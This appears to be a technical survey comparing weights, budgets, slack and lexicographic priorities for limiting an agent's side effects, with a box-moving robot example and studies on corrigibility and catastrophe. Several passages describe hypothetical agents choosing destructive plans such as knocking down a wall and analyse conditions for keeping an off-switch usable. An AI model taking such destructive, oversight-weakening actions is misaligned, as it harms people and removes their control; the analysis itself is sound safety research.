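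Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a monitoring task in which the right weights give no information. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to base. If it always chooses between its two options with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best it can do.

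Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and a weighted reward for each step at a site. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for one or both sites. If one site's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays at that site forever. If both weights are 1, every step earns the same reward, so all policies tie, including those that never visit the second site. Finding the right policy among them is as hard as the original problem.

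Ties matter less in some problems. Ramirez and colleagues show that if the objective is strictly convex and the limits are convex, only one policy performs best at the multiplier, and it also solves the constrained problem. A graph with thousands of plans may come close to this, since its upper edge can consist of many short stretches. A designer could then get near any average budget by adjusting the weight. The box-moving robot has only four plans, so its behaviour jumps from one plan to another as the weight changes.

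The multiplier is also the rate at which the best task return falls as the budget shrinks. Reducing the robot's budget from 3 to 2 lowers its best return from 7.6 to 6.8, a loss of 0.8. Below a budget of 1, the robot has to replace some of its Detour runs with Wait, and its return falls by 6 points per unit of budget. The rate never decreases as the budget shrinks, because the string gets steeper towards the left.

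*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) measures how much the loss rises as the budget tightens in two simulated systems. In one, a supervisor picks one of six controllers to fly a small drone to a height of one metre. Fast controllers track the target well but overshoot it, so the budget limits the average overshoot. Tightening the budget from 2 to 0.5 centimetres raised the lowest achievable tracking loss from 0.116 to 0.292 and the multiplier from 0.11 to 6.04. The multiplier is the added loss per unit of tightening, and one unit appears to be about 20 centimetres, judging from the study's reported safety margins. Tightening the budget by a millimetre therefore adds about 0.03 to the loss at the tight budget and about 0.0006 at the loose one.

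In the other system, a supervisor picks thermostat schedules that trade energy use against discomfort. Cutting the discomfort budget from 30 to 2 degree-hours a day raised the multiplier only from 0.10 to 0.34. The right weight therefore changed by a factor of about 55 for the drone and less than 4 for the building, a difference that a designer would struggle to guess in advance. Pandit and colleagues also tried capping the weight at 0.1, below the multiplier in both systems. The drone's overshoot then stayed near 2 centimetres, above its budget of 1.75, and the building's discomfort stayed near 29 degree-hours a day, above its budget of 10.

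A known safe policy limits how high the multiplier can be. With a budget of 3, Detour leaves 2 units unused and returns 1.6 points less than the best mixture, so the multiplier can't exceed 1.6 / 2 = 0.8. At a higher weight, Detour would score better than that mixture. Pandit and colleagues use such a bound to limit their search for a weight. If the estimated side effects jump from one side of the budget to the other as the weight changes, their method mixes the two policies on either side of the jump so that the estimated average equals the budget.

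### Priorities that differ between places

Wray and colleagues proved that some lexicographic MDPs have policies that no weighted sum can reproduce. Their example has four states, two objectives and no slack, and in each state the agent can stay or leave. The first objective has priority in states 1 and 3, and the second in states 2 and 4. The lexicographic policy is to stay in every state. With weights that sum to 1, the agent stays in both state 1 and state 2 only if the first objective's weight is exactly 1/3 and the ties go the right way. For states 3 and 4, it must be exactly 2/3.

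In a version with two rooms, the lexicographic robot puts the task first in the storeroom and a clean floor first in the nursery. A fast route gains 1 point and adds 2 units of dirt in the storeroom, while in the nursery it gains 3 points and adds 1 unit. The robot therefore takes the fast route in the storeroom and the careful one in the nursery. With a weighted penalty, it takes the fast route in the storeroom only if λ is at most 0.5 and the careful route in the nursery only if λ is at least 3, so no single λ produces both choices.

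The proof shows that one fixed weight isn't enough for the whole problem. A designer could still set a low weight in the storeroom and a high one in the nursery. A single reward function can also produce any deterministic policy if it gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for all others, though the designer would have to know the policy first.

The proof also depends on the priorities changing between states. In a finite problem with no slack and the same order in every state, some weight always reproduces the lexicographic choice. Suppose the task comes first. Let g be the difference in task return between the best deterministic policies and the next best, and let D be the largest difference in measured side effects between any two policies. If λ is above zero but below g/D, no reduction in side effects can make up for the loss of task return, and side effects still decide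 between policies that tie on the task.

For the box-moving robot, g is 3 and D is 6, so any positive λ below 0.5 guarantees Straight, although the true threshold is 0.8. If side effects come first, the same argument with the objectives swapped guarantees Wait at any λ above 10, although 6 is enough. The argument also holds for random policies, because their totals are averages of the deterministic policies' totals.

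This equivalence may be of little practical use. A real problem can have an enormous number of policies, and the best two may differ by a millionth of a point. The weight would then have to be so small that rounding errors would be larger than the weighted side effects. If the choices are continuous, there may be no suitable weight at all. Suppose the robot can shift its path by x metres, which loses x² points and avoids x units of dirt, and can also lift the box slightly, which avoids some dirt without losing points. If the task comes first, the robot should lift the box and not shift its path. At λ = 0 it has no reason to lift the box, and at any higher λ it shifts its path by λ/2 metres.

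### The case for keeping the weight

A budget can select every plan that a weight can, plus Edge. As the designer raises the budget or lowers the weight, plans appear in the same order, each with more side effects than the one before. So if no dangerous plan appears before Detour as the budget grows, none appears before it as the weight falls. A budget therefore seems to be the better rule, though there are still reasons to prefer a weight.

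One argument for a weight is that the agent won't make dirt for too little task return. Each step along the string gains less task return per unit of dirt than the last, and the agent stops when that rate falls below λ. It also skips Edge, which an agent with a budget of 4 would choose if it had to follow a single plan. This is a good argument if the owner cares about how much return each unit of dirt gains, but it doesn't help an owner who needs the best plan below a damage limit.

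Another possible advantage is a wider margin for error when a designer starts from a cautious setting and relaxes it in steps. Suppose Detour is a useful plan and Straight a harmful one. As a budget rises, Detour is first selected at 1 and Straight at 6, a factor of 6. As a weight falls, Detour is first selected at 6 and Straight at 0.8, a factor of 7.5. The weight therefore gives the wider margin, and it also avoids selecting Edge.

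This advantage depends on Detour's return. If Detour returned 4 instead of 6, it would be selected at weights between 1.2 and 4, a factor of only 3.3, while the budget's factor would still be 6. In general, suppose the harmful plan causes k times the side effects of the useful plan, and doing nothing scores zero on both objectives. The weight then has a larger factor than the budget only if the useful plan's return is more than k/(2k − 1) times the harmful plan's, which is just over half for large k.

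A harmful plan with a very high task return is a more serious problem. If it returned more than 6 points per unit of side effects, the robot would switch from Wait to that plan as the weight fell and would never take Detour. Under a rising budget, the robot would still choose Detour first as long as Detour had fewer side effects than the harmful plan. Limiting the task return reduces this danger. If no plan can return more than 10 points, a harmful plan can displace Detour only if it has fewer than about 1.7 units of side effects. The case for the weight is therefore reasonable when returns have a known upper limit and useful plans come close to it, but a cap on side effects is safer when there is no such limit.

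The strongest practical reason to use a weight is computation. A weight leaves the designer with an ordinary MDP, whereas limits on averages make the best deterministic policy hard to find. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains this with the puzzle of finding a round trip that visits every place on a map exactly once. Suppose an agent earns 1 each time it leaves its starting place. With discounting, its total depends on how many steps it takes to return. If there are N places, the limits can require the total that comes from returning every N steps, which a deterministic agent can only earn by solving the puzzle. A designer who insists on a deterministic agent may therefore have to accept a weight or an approximate solution.

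### Changes of unit

Changing the scales also affects the rules differently. The table starts with four settings that all lead to Detour: a weight of 1, a slack of 4, a slack of 40% of the best return, and a budget of 1. It shows what the robot does if the designer changes the scales but not the setting, and the robot has to follow a single plan.

| Change | λ = 1 | δ = 4 | Slack of 40% | B = 1 |
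|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply task returns by 10 | **Straight** | **Straight** | Detour | Detour |
| Multiply side-effect costs by 10 | **Wait** | Detour | Detour | **Wait** |
| Multiply both by 10 | Detour | **Straight** | Detour | **Wait** |
| Add 20 to every task return | Detour | Detour | **Wait** | Detour |
| Add 1 to every side-effect cost | Detour | Detour | Detour | **Wait** |

Multiplying every return by the same positive number doesn't change which policies a percentage slack allows, but adding a constant can. Adding 20 to every return raises the best return to 30, so a 40% slack grows from 4 points to 12 and Wait qualifies. A budget has a similar weakness. If the side-effect measure starts to count dust that settles on the rug whatever the robot does, the old budget may be too small for the robot to do the task.

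## Whether the task or the side effects should come first

Slack puts the task first, while an impact budget puts the limit on side effects first. Either order is defensible if the worst possible side effect is minor, such as a dirty rug. The choice matters more when an agent can do serious damage.

Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the task first because a robot that avoids all harm by standing still doesn't do what people deployed it to do. They make an exception for safety-critical side effects, which they think can justify taking the system out of service and correcting its reward.

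That restriction is reasonable but hard to apply in advance, because designers who didn't foresee a side effect can't know how severe it will be.

Agents that run code or send emails may cause severe harm during an ordinary task. *TAP* (2026), a study of how to train such agents to act safely, describes their safety failures as rare events in which a single harmful step can do irreversible damage. The usual training reward penalizes extra effort, so checking before a risky step slightly lowers the reward in every run. Averaged over many successful runs, the occasional catastrophe has little effect on the reward, which weakens the training signal for safety. *TAP* argues that the user should decide whether the added safety is worth the extra effort.

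Slack can handle rare damage better than a weighted penalty. Suppose a check lowers the task score by 0.1 points and prevents 50 units of damage in one run out of a thousand, or 0.05 units on average. With a weighted penalty at λ = 1, the agent skips the check because it would lose more points than it saves. With a slack of 0.1 or more, the agent makes the check unless it can reduce side effects more by using the slack another way. An agent that puts the task first can therefore still be careful, as long as the careful plan's task score is within the slack of the best plan's.

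### A plan with a very high return

Suppose the robot finds a fifth plan, Demolish, which knocks down a wall to open a much faster route. It has a task return of 100 and causes 50 units of side effects. The table shows what the robot does if it must follow a single plan.

| Rule | Without Demolish | With Demolish |
|---|---|---|
| Slack of 4 | Detour | **Demolish** |
| Slack of 40% of the best return | Detour | **Demolish** |
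| Weight of 1 | Detour | **Demolish** |
| Weight of 2 | Detour | Detour |
| Budget of 1 | Detour | Detour |
| Minimum task return of 6 | Detour | Detour |

The best return is now 100, and the next best plan, Straight, returns only 10. Any slack below 90 therefore leaves Demolish as the only acceptable plan. A slack of 40% sets the minimum return at 60, which only Demolish meets. The robot would make the same choice if Demolish caused 50 million units of side effects, because slack limits the loss on the task but not the harm.

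A weight at least accounts for the size of the harm. Demolish scores 100 − 50λ and Detour scores 6 − λ, so the robot prefers Detour when λ is above about 1.9. With a weight of 2, the robot chooses Detour by a small margin, but it would choose Demolish if Demolish returned 110 instead of 100.

Slack fails because it measures the loss from the best achievable return, which a single extreme plan can raise. The last row shows that the problem doesn't come from putting the task first. A fixed minimum of 6, like the amount of food the hungry ass needs, also gives the task priority, but Demolish has no advantage once several plans meet it.

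A budget passes the test reliably only if it holds in every run. If it only limits average impact to 3, the robot could choose Demolish in 2 runs out of 49 and Detour in the rest. Its average return would be about 9.8, compared with 7.6 for the best mixture of Detour and Straight. A per-run cap of 3 allows only Wait and Detour.

Extreme plans are a bigger concern for more capable agents, which can find and carry out plans that others can't. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. The paper discusses a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If the agent acted at random, it would struggle to get a change accepted, let alone damage the grid.

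To make the reward safe, a designer would have to provide an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The proofs cover agents that maximise a single reward fixed independently of the environment, so they don't apply directly to slack or budgets, but they still give designers a reason to distrust the best achievable return as a reference point.

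### Side effects first

If the box-moving robot gives avoiding side effects strict priority over its task, it waits, because Wait is the only plan with a side-effect score of zero. The same happens with any impact measure that gives inaction the lowest score, unless a useful plan scores equally low.

A strict order is more useful when every option completes the task. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the rules on a problem where an agent must reach a target near an unsafe region. Under a strict order with safety first, the agent takes a path that avoids the region entirely. Under a penalty, it takes a shorter path through the region. Under a limit on time spent in the region, it can take either path, depending on how tight the limit is. Similarly, if the box-moving robot could not wait, it would choose Detour under a strict order.

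Allowing some slack on side effects makes the order more practical. If C_min is the lowest side-effect cost that any policy can achieve, and δ_side is the slack, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\;J_{\text{task}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{side}}(\pi)\le C_{\min}+\delta_{\text{side}}$$

Slack on side effects is an impact budget measured from the lowest achievable side-effect cost instead of from zero. For the box-moving robot, that minimum is zero, so a slack of 1 is the same as a budget of 1. If every side-effect cost rose by 1, a budget of 1 would make the robot wait, while a slack of 1 would still allow Detour.

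With this rule, some policy always meets the limit, but the limit rises with the harm the agent can't avoid. If the robot has a leaking battery and even its cleanest plan causes 20 units of damage, a slack of 1 allows 21. With a fixed budget of 1, the designer would instead learn that no plan is acceptable.

### Low impact in a corrigible agent

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also ranks low impact above the task. A corrigible agent lets people correct it and switch it off. Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores, in this order:

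1. Deference, which rewards waiting for a person's approval.
2. Keeping the off-switch usable.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Low impact.
5. The task, with a reward between −K and K.

The impact score is a version of attainable utility preservation for an agent that can't observe everything, so it uses the values the agent expects under its current beliefs.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ chosen so that the sum behaves like a strict order. For impact and the task, the condition is

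$$\alpha_4>\frac{2K}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

where c is the smallest impact above zero that the measure can register. Reducing the impact to zero gains at least cα₄ and loses at most 2Kα₅ on the task, so low impact always wins. If K is 1 and c is 0.01, the weight on impact has to be more than 200 times the weight on the task.

As with the strict orders discussed earlier, no finite weight is large enough if impacts can be arbitrarily small. Nayebi lists continuous actions, which can have such impacts, as future work.

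The limit on the task reward matters too. If the box-moving robot earned nothing extra for a return above 10, Demolish would be worth no more than Straight but would cause over eight times the side effects.

Nayebi's first theorem covers a one-round game. The assistant can switch itself off, wait for a person to approve or refuse, or act immediately, which disables the off-switch. With suitable weights, every optimal assistant waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has no impact, and only then maximises the task reward. The proof replaces any message that has an impact with a truthful one that has none, so it assumes that such a message exists. It may not exist if the person approves a task that itself affects the auxiliary goals.

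Since the assistant always waits for approval, the person decides what it does. In Nayebi's example, acting has a utility of −2, switching off has a utility of −1, and a careless person approves everything, so the assistant does harm even though it is perfectly corrigible. To guarantee an average benefit of at least zero, Nayebi assumes that the person refuses whenever refusing has the higher expected utility, and that an immediate shutdown has an expected utility of at least zero.

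In practice, the agent would have to learn the five scores. Nayebi proved that the probability of failure in a single round has an upper bound that grows in proportion to the errors in the scores and in planning. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't lower this bound, because it magnifies the errors too.

The theorem for several rounds has much stricter conditions. The safety margin for impact must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights on the four safety scores and the largest weighted task reward. The margin is less than α₄, and the required gaps between the weights make the sum more than 4.5α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means a discount factor γ below 0.1.

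Nayebi doesn't state this consequence, but notes that when γ is 0.5 or more, raising the highest weight isn't enough and the designer has to clip the rewards. With γ below 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value, and the bound on failure grows more than tenfold with each extra round. So the theorem offers little assurance for an agent that has to plan a long task.

### Aiming for a fixed level

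An agent can also have a task goal without trying to do the task as well as possible. SatisfIA, a research project on what it calls aspiration-based agents, gives the agent a target for its expected total, such as 6 points, which Demolish would overshoot by 94. Satisficing instead accepts any result above a minimum, so it still allows the agent to maximise.

The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it can achieve from each state. If its model of the world is correct, it can hit any target between the two. In each state, it selects one action with an expected total at or below the target and another with an expected total at or above it. It then chooses between them with probabilities that make the average equal the target, adjusts the target for the next state, and repeats the process.

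Hitting a target on average doesn't make an agent safe. The box-moving robot would average 6 points if it chose Demolish in 6% of runs and waited in the rest. SatisfIA's researchers give a similar example of an agent meant to restore the earth's temperature to its pre-industrial level, which could meet that goal on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

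Their algorithm therefore looks for moderate actions. Usually, many policies hit a given target but very few achieve the maximum, so the agent can also apply other criteria, such as low impact. The researchers discuss filtering actions by one criterion after another, which resembles slack and prevents the unlimited trade-offs that a weighted sum allows. They also advise against strictly minimising any safety score, since the score may be wrong, and prefer to keep some randomness.

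But good criteria are hard to find. In one example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. A criterion meant to discourage extreme actions made it pick the maximum on the first two days. A similar criterion made it pick nothing for four days, so it had to pick the maximum on the last two. The researchers attribute both failures to criteria that look only one step ahead.

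*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extended the approach to several measures. The user specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, for example ten pieces of fruit at a cost of no more than one euro each. The designer of the box-moving robot could ask for a task return between 5 and 7 and a side-effect score of at most 2, without giving either objective priority.

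Working out everything an agent could achieve on several measures would take too long, so Dima and colleagues' planner calculates the results of d + 1 reference policies for d measures. It then considers only the totals that mixtures of those policies can reach. At every step, it keeps the set of acceptable totals within this range, shrinking the set if necessary. The method requires a correct model and an environment in which no state can occur twice.

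The limits still apply only to averages. The robot would meet both by taking Detour in 70% of runs, Wait in 28% and Demolish in 2%, which gives an average return of 6.2 and an average side-effect cost of 1.7. The designer has to rule out such policies with further criteria or a per-run cap.

### The continuity axiom

A strict order of priority conflicts with a standard assumption about rational preferences. In expected utility theory, an agent ranks lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If its ranking satisfies four axioms, the agent behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number and preferred the lottery with the highest average.

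- **Completeness:** the agent can rank any two lotteries, possibly as equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

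Suppose an owner prefers Straight to Detour, and either to a house fire. Continuity implies that at some probability of fire, perhaps one in a billion, Straight with that risk is exactly as good as Detour without it. An owner who gives fire safety strict priority would reject the risk at any probability above zero.

Hausner proved in 1954 that the other three axioms lead to a list of numbers for each outcome, which the agent compares in lexicographic order. His theorem doesn't specify how long the list has to be. At NeurIPS 2025, Shakerinava and colleagues showed that two numbers are enough if continuity holds among the safe outcomes and there is one unsafe outcome, so bad that the agent won't accept any probability of it in exchange for a better safe outcome. The agent then compares options by the probability of staying safe and considers ordinary utility only when those probabilities are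 equal.

A finite lexicographic MDP with suitable discounting has a policy that is optimal from every starting state and needs neither memory nor random choices, even though its preferences violate continuity. A constrained MDP may have no such policy. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the independence axiom, which constrained MDPs violate along with continuity.

The box-moving robot shows how a budget violates independence. If the budget allows an average of 3 units of side effects, Detour is acceptable and Straight isn't. Now suppose that, whichever plan the robot chooses, a coin toss decides whether it carries out the plan or waits. The ranking reverses, because Straight now averages 3 units of side effects, which fits the budget, and returns 5 points on average, compared with 3 for Detour.

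These results support strict orders but not slack, because slack over the whole run also leads to constrained MDPs and so can lose the same properties. Strict orders have a drawback, though. A robot that puts fire safety strictly first never moves the box if moving it carries even a slightly higher risk of fire than standing still.

### Choices that depend on the other options

Slack can also make the choice between two plans depend on whether a third is available. With a slack of 4, the robot takes Detour. If someone unlocks a door, the robot gains another plan, Shortcut, with a return of 14 and a side-effect score of 7. The minimum acceptable return then rises from 6 to 10, which rules out Detour. Straight and Shortcut both qualify, and the robot takes Straight because it has fewer side effects.

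The robot now drives across the rug, even though it doesn't use the new door and neither Detour nor Straight has changed. A slack of 40% has the same result, because it sets the minimum at 8.4. A designer who tested the robot with the door locked would have had no warning of this.

When the robot has only two of these plans to choose from, its choices go round in a circle.

| Available plans | Difference in task return | Choice with a slack of 4 |
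|---|---|---|
| Detour and Straight | 4 | Detour |
| Straight and Shortcut | 4 | Straight |
| Detour and Shortcut | 8 | Shortcut |

The psychologist Amos Tversky described this pattern in human choices in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He considers an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer chooses the applicant with the higher IQ score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and the more experienced applicant otherwise. Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Small differences in IQ scores can add up to more than 3 points, so the employer may prefer the first applicant to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

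Tversky tested whether people choose like this by offering students gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. He selected eight of the 18 students because they seemed likely to show the pattern, and had them choose repeatedly between pairs of gambles. Six of the eight made circular choices, and the result was statistically significant for five. They tended to choose the larger prize when the chances of winning were similar and the better chance when the chances were far apart.

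*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines these data and those from more than 20 other studies, and argues that there is still no clear evidence of circular preferences. Whether or not people have such preferences, a robot that follows the slack rule will make the choices in the table.

The robot can still choose when all three plans are available. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) extends Tversky's rule to larger sets of options. The procedure takes the criteria in order and discards options that fall too far below the best. Applied to a list of plans, this is the slack rule. It produces a definite choice even when the pairwise choices are circular, but adding an option that the agent doesn't take can change that choice.

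A fixed weight or a fixed per-run budget doesn't have this problem. With either, a new plan can change the robot's choice only if the robot chooses that plan. For example, the robot switches from Detour to Shortcut, which scores 7, at λ = 1, but stays with Detour when it has a budget of 1.

A budget measured from the minimum does depend on the other options. Suppose waiting isn't an option and the robot may cause 3 units of side effects above the minimum. Detour has the smallest side effects, at 1 unit, so the limit is 4 and the robot takes Edge. If the robot can also wait, the minimum is 0 and the limit is 3, so it takes Detour. Adding the option to wait makes this robot more careful, whereas adding an option with a high task return can make an agent with slack less careful.

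It is sometimes reasonable to judge a plan by comparing it with the other options. An owner may consider 6 points a good result when the maximum is 10 and a poor one when it is 14. But the owner probably wouldn't want the robot to compare a plan with one that knocks down a wall.

A designer can prevent this by applying slack only to plans within a cap on side effects. With a cap of 6 on each run, the best return is 10 whether or not Demolish and Shortcut are available, and the robot takes Detour with a slack of 4. A cap of 6 on the average across runs would be too weak, because it would allow Demolish in about one run in ten and raise the best return to about 15.6. The combined rule puts preventing severe damage ahead of the task, and the task ahead of avoiding a little dirt. The availability of one plan within the cap can still change which plan the robot chooses, so with a cap of 7, Shortcut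 would again make it take Straight.

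## Agents that learn a priority order or a budget

The planning methods for slack and budgets start from a model that gives the probability of every outcome, so they can calculate the best achievable task return, V*. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate V* from experience, and any error in the estimate shifts the minimum task return by the same amount. If the box-moving robot hasn't discovered Straight yet, the best return it knows of is 7, and a slack of 4 lets it accept any plan that returns at least 3. Such a plan could return 7 points less than the true best of 10. If noisy data lead the robot to estimate V* as 13, the minimum is 9 and only Straight qualifies.

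An impact budget is also hard to keep while an agent is still learning. A robot that doesn't know that pushing a box across a rug dirties the rug may find out only by doing it. Unless the robot trains in a simulator or someone tells it about the rug, it can exceed the budget before it learns how to stay within it.

Many learned agents use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the best return available after taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves the estimate a little towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the next state:

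$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. An agent with several objectives keeps a separate Q for each.

### A threshold on impact

Research on learned priorities rarely deals with side effects. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, are an exception. Their agents receive a task reward and a separate impact reward, which is the change in a score Φ for the state of the world. Φ is zero while everything is as it was at the start and negative once something has changed. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel:

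$$\sum_t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_{\text{end}})-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

An agent that opens a door loses a point and gets it back by closing the door. This gives it a reason to clean up, which the stepwise inaction baseline doesn't. But the measure ignores temporary harm, and it compares the world with the starting state, which can give an agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause.

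The agents choose actions by a thresholded lexicographic rule. In one version, the agent picks the action with the highest task return among those that meet a threshold on impact. This resembles an impact budget more than slack on the task. But if no action meets the threshold, the agent picks the one with the least impact, whereas a budget would leave it without a solution.

Vamplew and colleagues compared these agents with a single-objective Q-learning agent. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, later added a weighted penalty to the comparison, using the same four grid worlds:

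- In Doors, the agent can reach its goal in 6 moves if it leaves doors open behind it, in 8 if it closes them, and in 10 if it takes a corridor without doors.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays for good, or take more steps to push it somewhere it can be moved from again.
- In Breakable Bottles, the agent delivers two bottles. If it carries both at once, it may drop one, which breaks.
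- Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.

A performance score hidden from the agent subtracts 10 points for leaving a door open, 25 for each wall the box ends up against, and 50 for each bottle left on the ground. Smith and colleagues report that the thresholded agent performed optimally in all four worlds after training, so they focused on the average score during 5,000 training episodes. They tested an equal-weight sum of the two rewards and also multiplied the impact reward by various factors, which for a weighted sum is the same as changing λ.

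| Grid world | Threshold | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 3.87 | −0.47 | 5.75 | 3.95 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 | −14.97 | −14.95 | 10.86 |
| Breakable Bottles | 1.81 | 1.48 | 5.61 | 6.05 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.09 | 28.76 | 28.72 | 27.42 |

The threshold did far better than the equal weight (λ = 1) in Doors and Sokoban, but mainly because that weight was too small. In Doors, closing the doors takes two extra moves, which lose 2 points of task reward, and saves 1 point of impact. An agent with λ = 1 therefore leaves them open, but would close them with any weight above 2. At λ = 100, the weighted agent scored slightly higher than the thresholded one in three worlds and much higher in Breakable Bottles. The results show that a good weight is hard to choose, since 10 was ample for Doors and far too small for Sokoban, but not that a threshold beats a well-chosen weight.

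A threshold also has to match the scale of the impact reward. When Smith and colleagues divided the impact reward by ten without changing the threshold, the thresholded agent's score in Sokoban fell from 10.76 to −14.95. Multiplying the impact reward by 100 lowered the agent's score in Unbreakable Bottles from 27.09 to 14.60. Rescaling the task reward made almost no difference, as expected of a rule that works like a budget.

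Thresholded agents can also get stuck while learning. Vamplew and colleagues found that an agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of exceeding the threshold seemed too high. Smith and colleagues tried to avoid this with a smooth function that gives disproportionate weight to large losses on any objective. The function raised the average score during training in three of the worlds, but in Sokoban the agent using it scored −10.29, about 21 points below the threshold.

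### Why thresholded Q-learning can fail

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the general form of this method, caps the value of each objective except the last at a threshold τ:

$$\hat Q_i(s,a)=\min\big(\tau_i,\,Q_i(s,a)\big)$$

The agent keeps the actions with the highest capped value on the first objective, then compares those actions on the next objective. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu examine why this often goes wrong.

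One reason is that Q covers only future rewards, while the threshold is for the whole run. Suppose the robot may cause 3 units of side effects and has already caused 2. A route that adds 3 more appears to meet the threshold because Q leaves out the first 2, so the robot may take it and finish with 5. The same mistake can make a robot pursue more task reward than it needs. If it needs 6 points on the task and already has 5, it will still look for a route that earns 6 more, even if that route crosses the rug and one that avoids it would earn the last point.

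The remedy is to add past rewards to the state, as an agent does when it tracks its remaining budget. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) points out that a policy that depends on past rewards needs the reward signal for as long as it runs, whereas an ordinary trained policy can run without it. If people scored the side effects during training, they must keep scoring them after deployment or a learned model must take over.

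The other reason is that thresholds break a condition of the Bellman equation, which value iteration and Q-learning use to compute an action's value from the value of the next state. The condition is that the best way to continue doesn't depend on how the agent reached its current state. Without it, the usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies.

Tercan and Prabhu found that the method fails on a common kind of problem, where the first objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the route. For example, suppose the robot earns 1 point for reaching the other side of the room, with no discounting. Moving and waiting have the same task value in every state, because the robot can always cross later. Waiting causes no dirt, so the robot breaks the tie by waiting at every step and never crosses.

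Tercan and Prabhu cite earlier work in which the thresholded method did much better than a weighted sum when most of the good plans lay below the convex hull, where no choice of weights selects them. The weighted sum did better when rewards arrived during the run instead of only at the end, because the thresholded agent ignores rewards it has already received.

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) describes thresholded ordering as particularly sensitive to noisy estimates and likely to have more trouble with neural networks, which add errors of their own. Suppose the box-moving robot needs a task return of 6 and estimates Detour's return as 5.9 instead of 6. Detour then falls below the threshold, so the robot takes Edge, which causes four times the side effects. With a weighted penalty at a weight of 1, the same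 error lowers Detour's score from 5 to 4.9, and Detour is still the best plan.

Overestimates are a particular risk under slack because an inflated V* raises the minimum task return, which can exclude careful plans. Q-learning tends to overestimate because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, identify sensitivity to overestimation as a general problem for such methods.

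### Convergence proofs

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed two families of algorithms that provably converge under certain conditions. The value-based family is a learned version of value iteration with local slack. It learns a Q-function for each objective and removes actions in the same way, with a small tolerance τ in place of η.

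The algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the problem is finite, the rewards are bounded, and either future rewards are discounted or every run ends. The learning rates must also shrink at a suitable pace. Two further conditions matter more in practice:

- The agent must take every action in every state infinitely often. For a robot that is learning about side effects, this includes the harmful actions.
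- The tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which a designer usually can't know in advance. Taken literally, this condition rules out exact ties, and without ties the second objective would never decide anything. Skalse and colleagues presumably mean the smallest difference between actions whose values are not equal.

Another result shows that, for any tolerance τ, the agent loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on the first objective in the limit, the same bound that Wray and colleagues proved for planning. It also does at most τ/(1 − γ) worse on the second objective than a policy that follows the strict order. This is weak protection against side effects when the task comes first. The box-moving robot takes Straight under the strict order, so the result guarantees only that its side-effect cost won't be much above 6.

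The policy-based family adjusts the parameters θ of a policy directly, which suits problems with too many states for a table. If the task comes first, the agent learns to maximise task return and records its current estimate of the best return, k. More slowly, it learns to reduce side effects while keeping the task return above k − τ. A multiplier λ enforces this condition by adding λ times the task return to the side-effect objective, and the agent keeps adjusting it:

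$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,[\,k-\tau-\hat J_{\text{task}}(\theta)\,]\big)$$

Here ρ is a small step size and Ĵ is an estimate from recent runs. When the task return falls too low, λ rises and the task gets more weight. The different speeds let the estimate of the best return settle before the agent relies on it.

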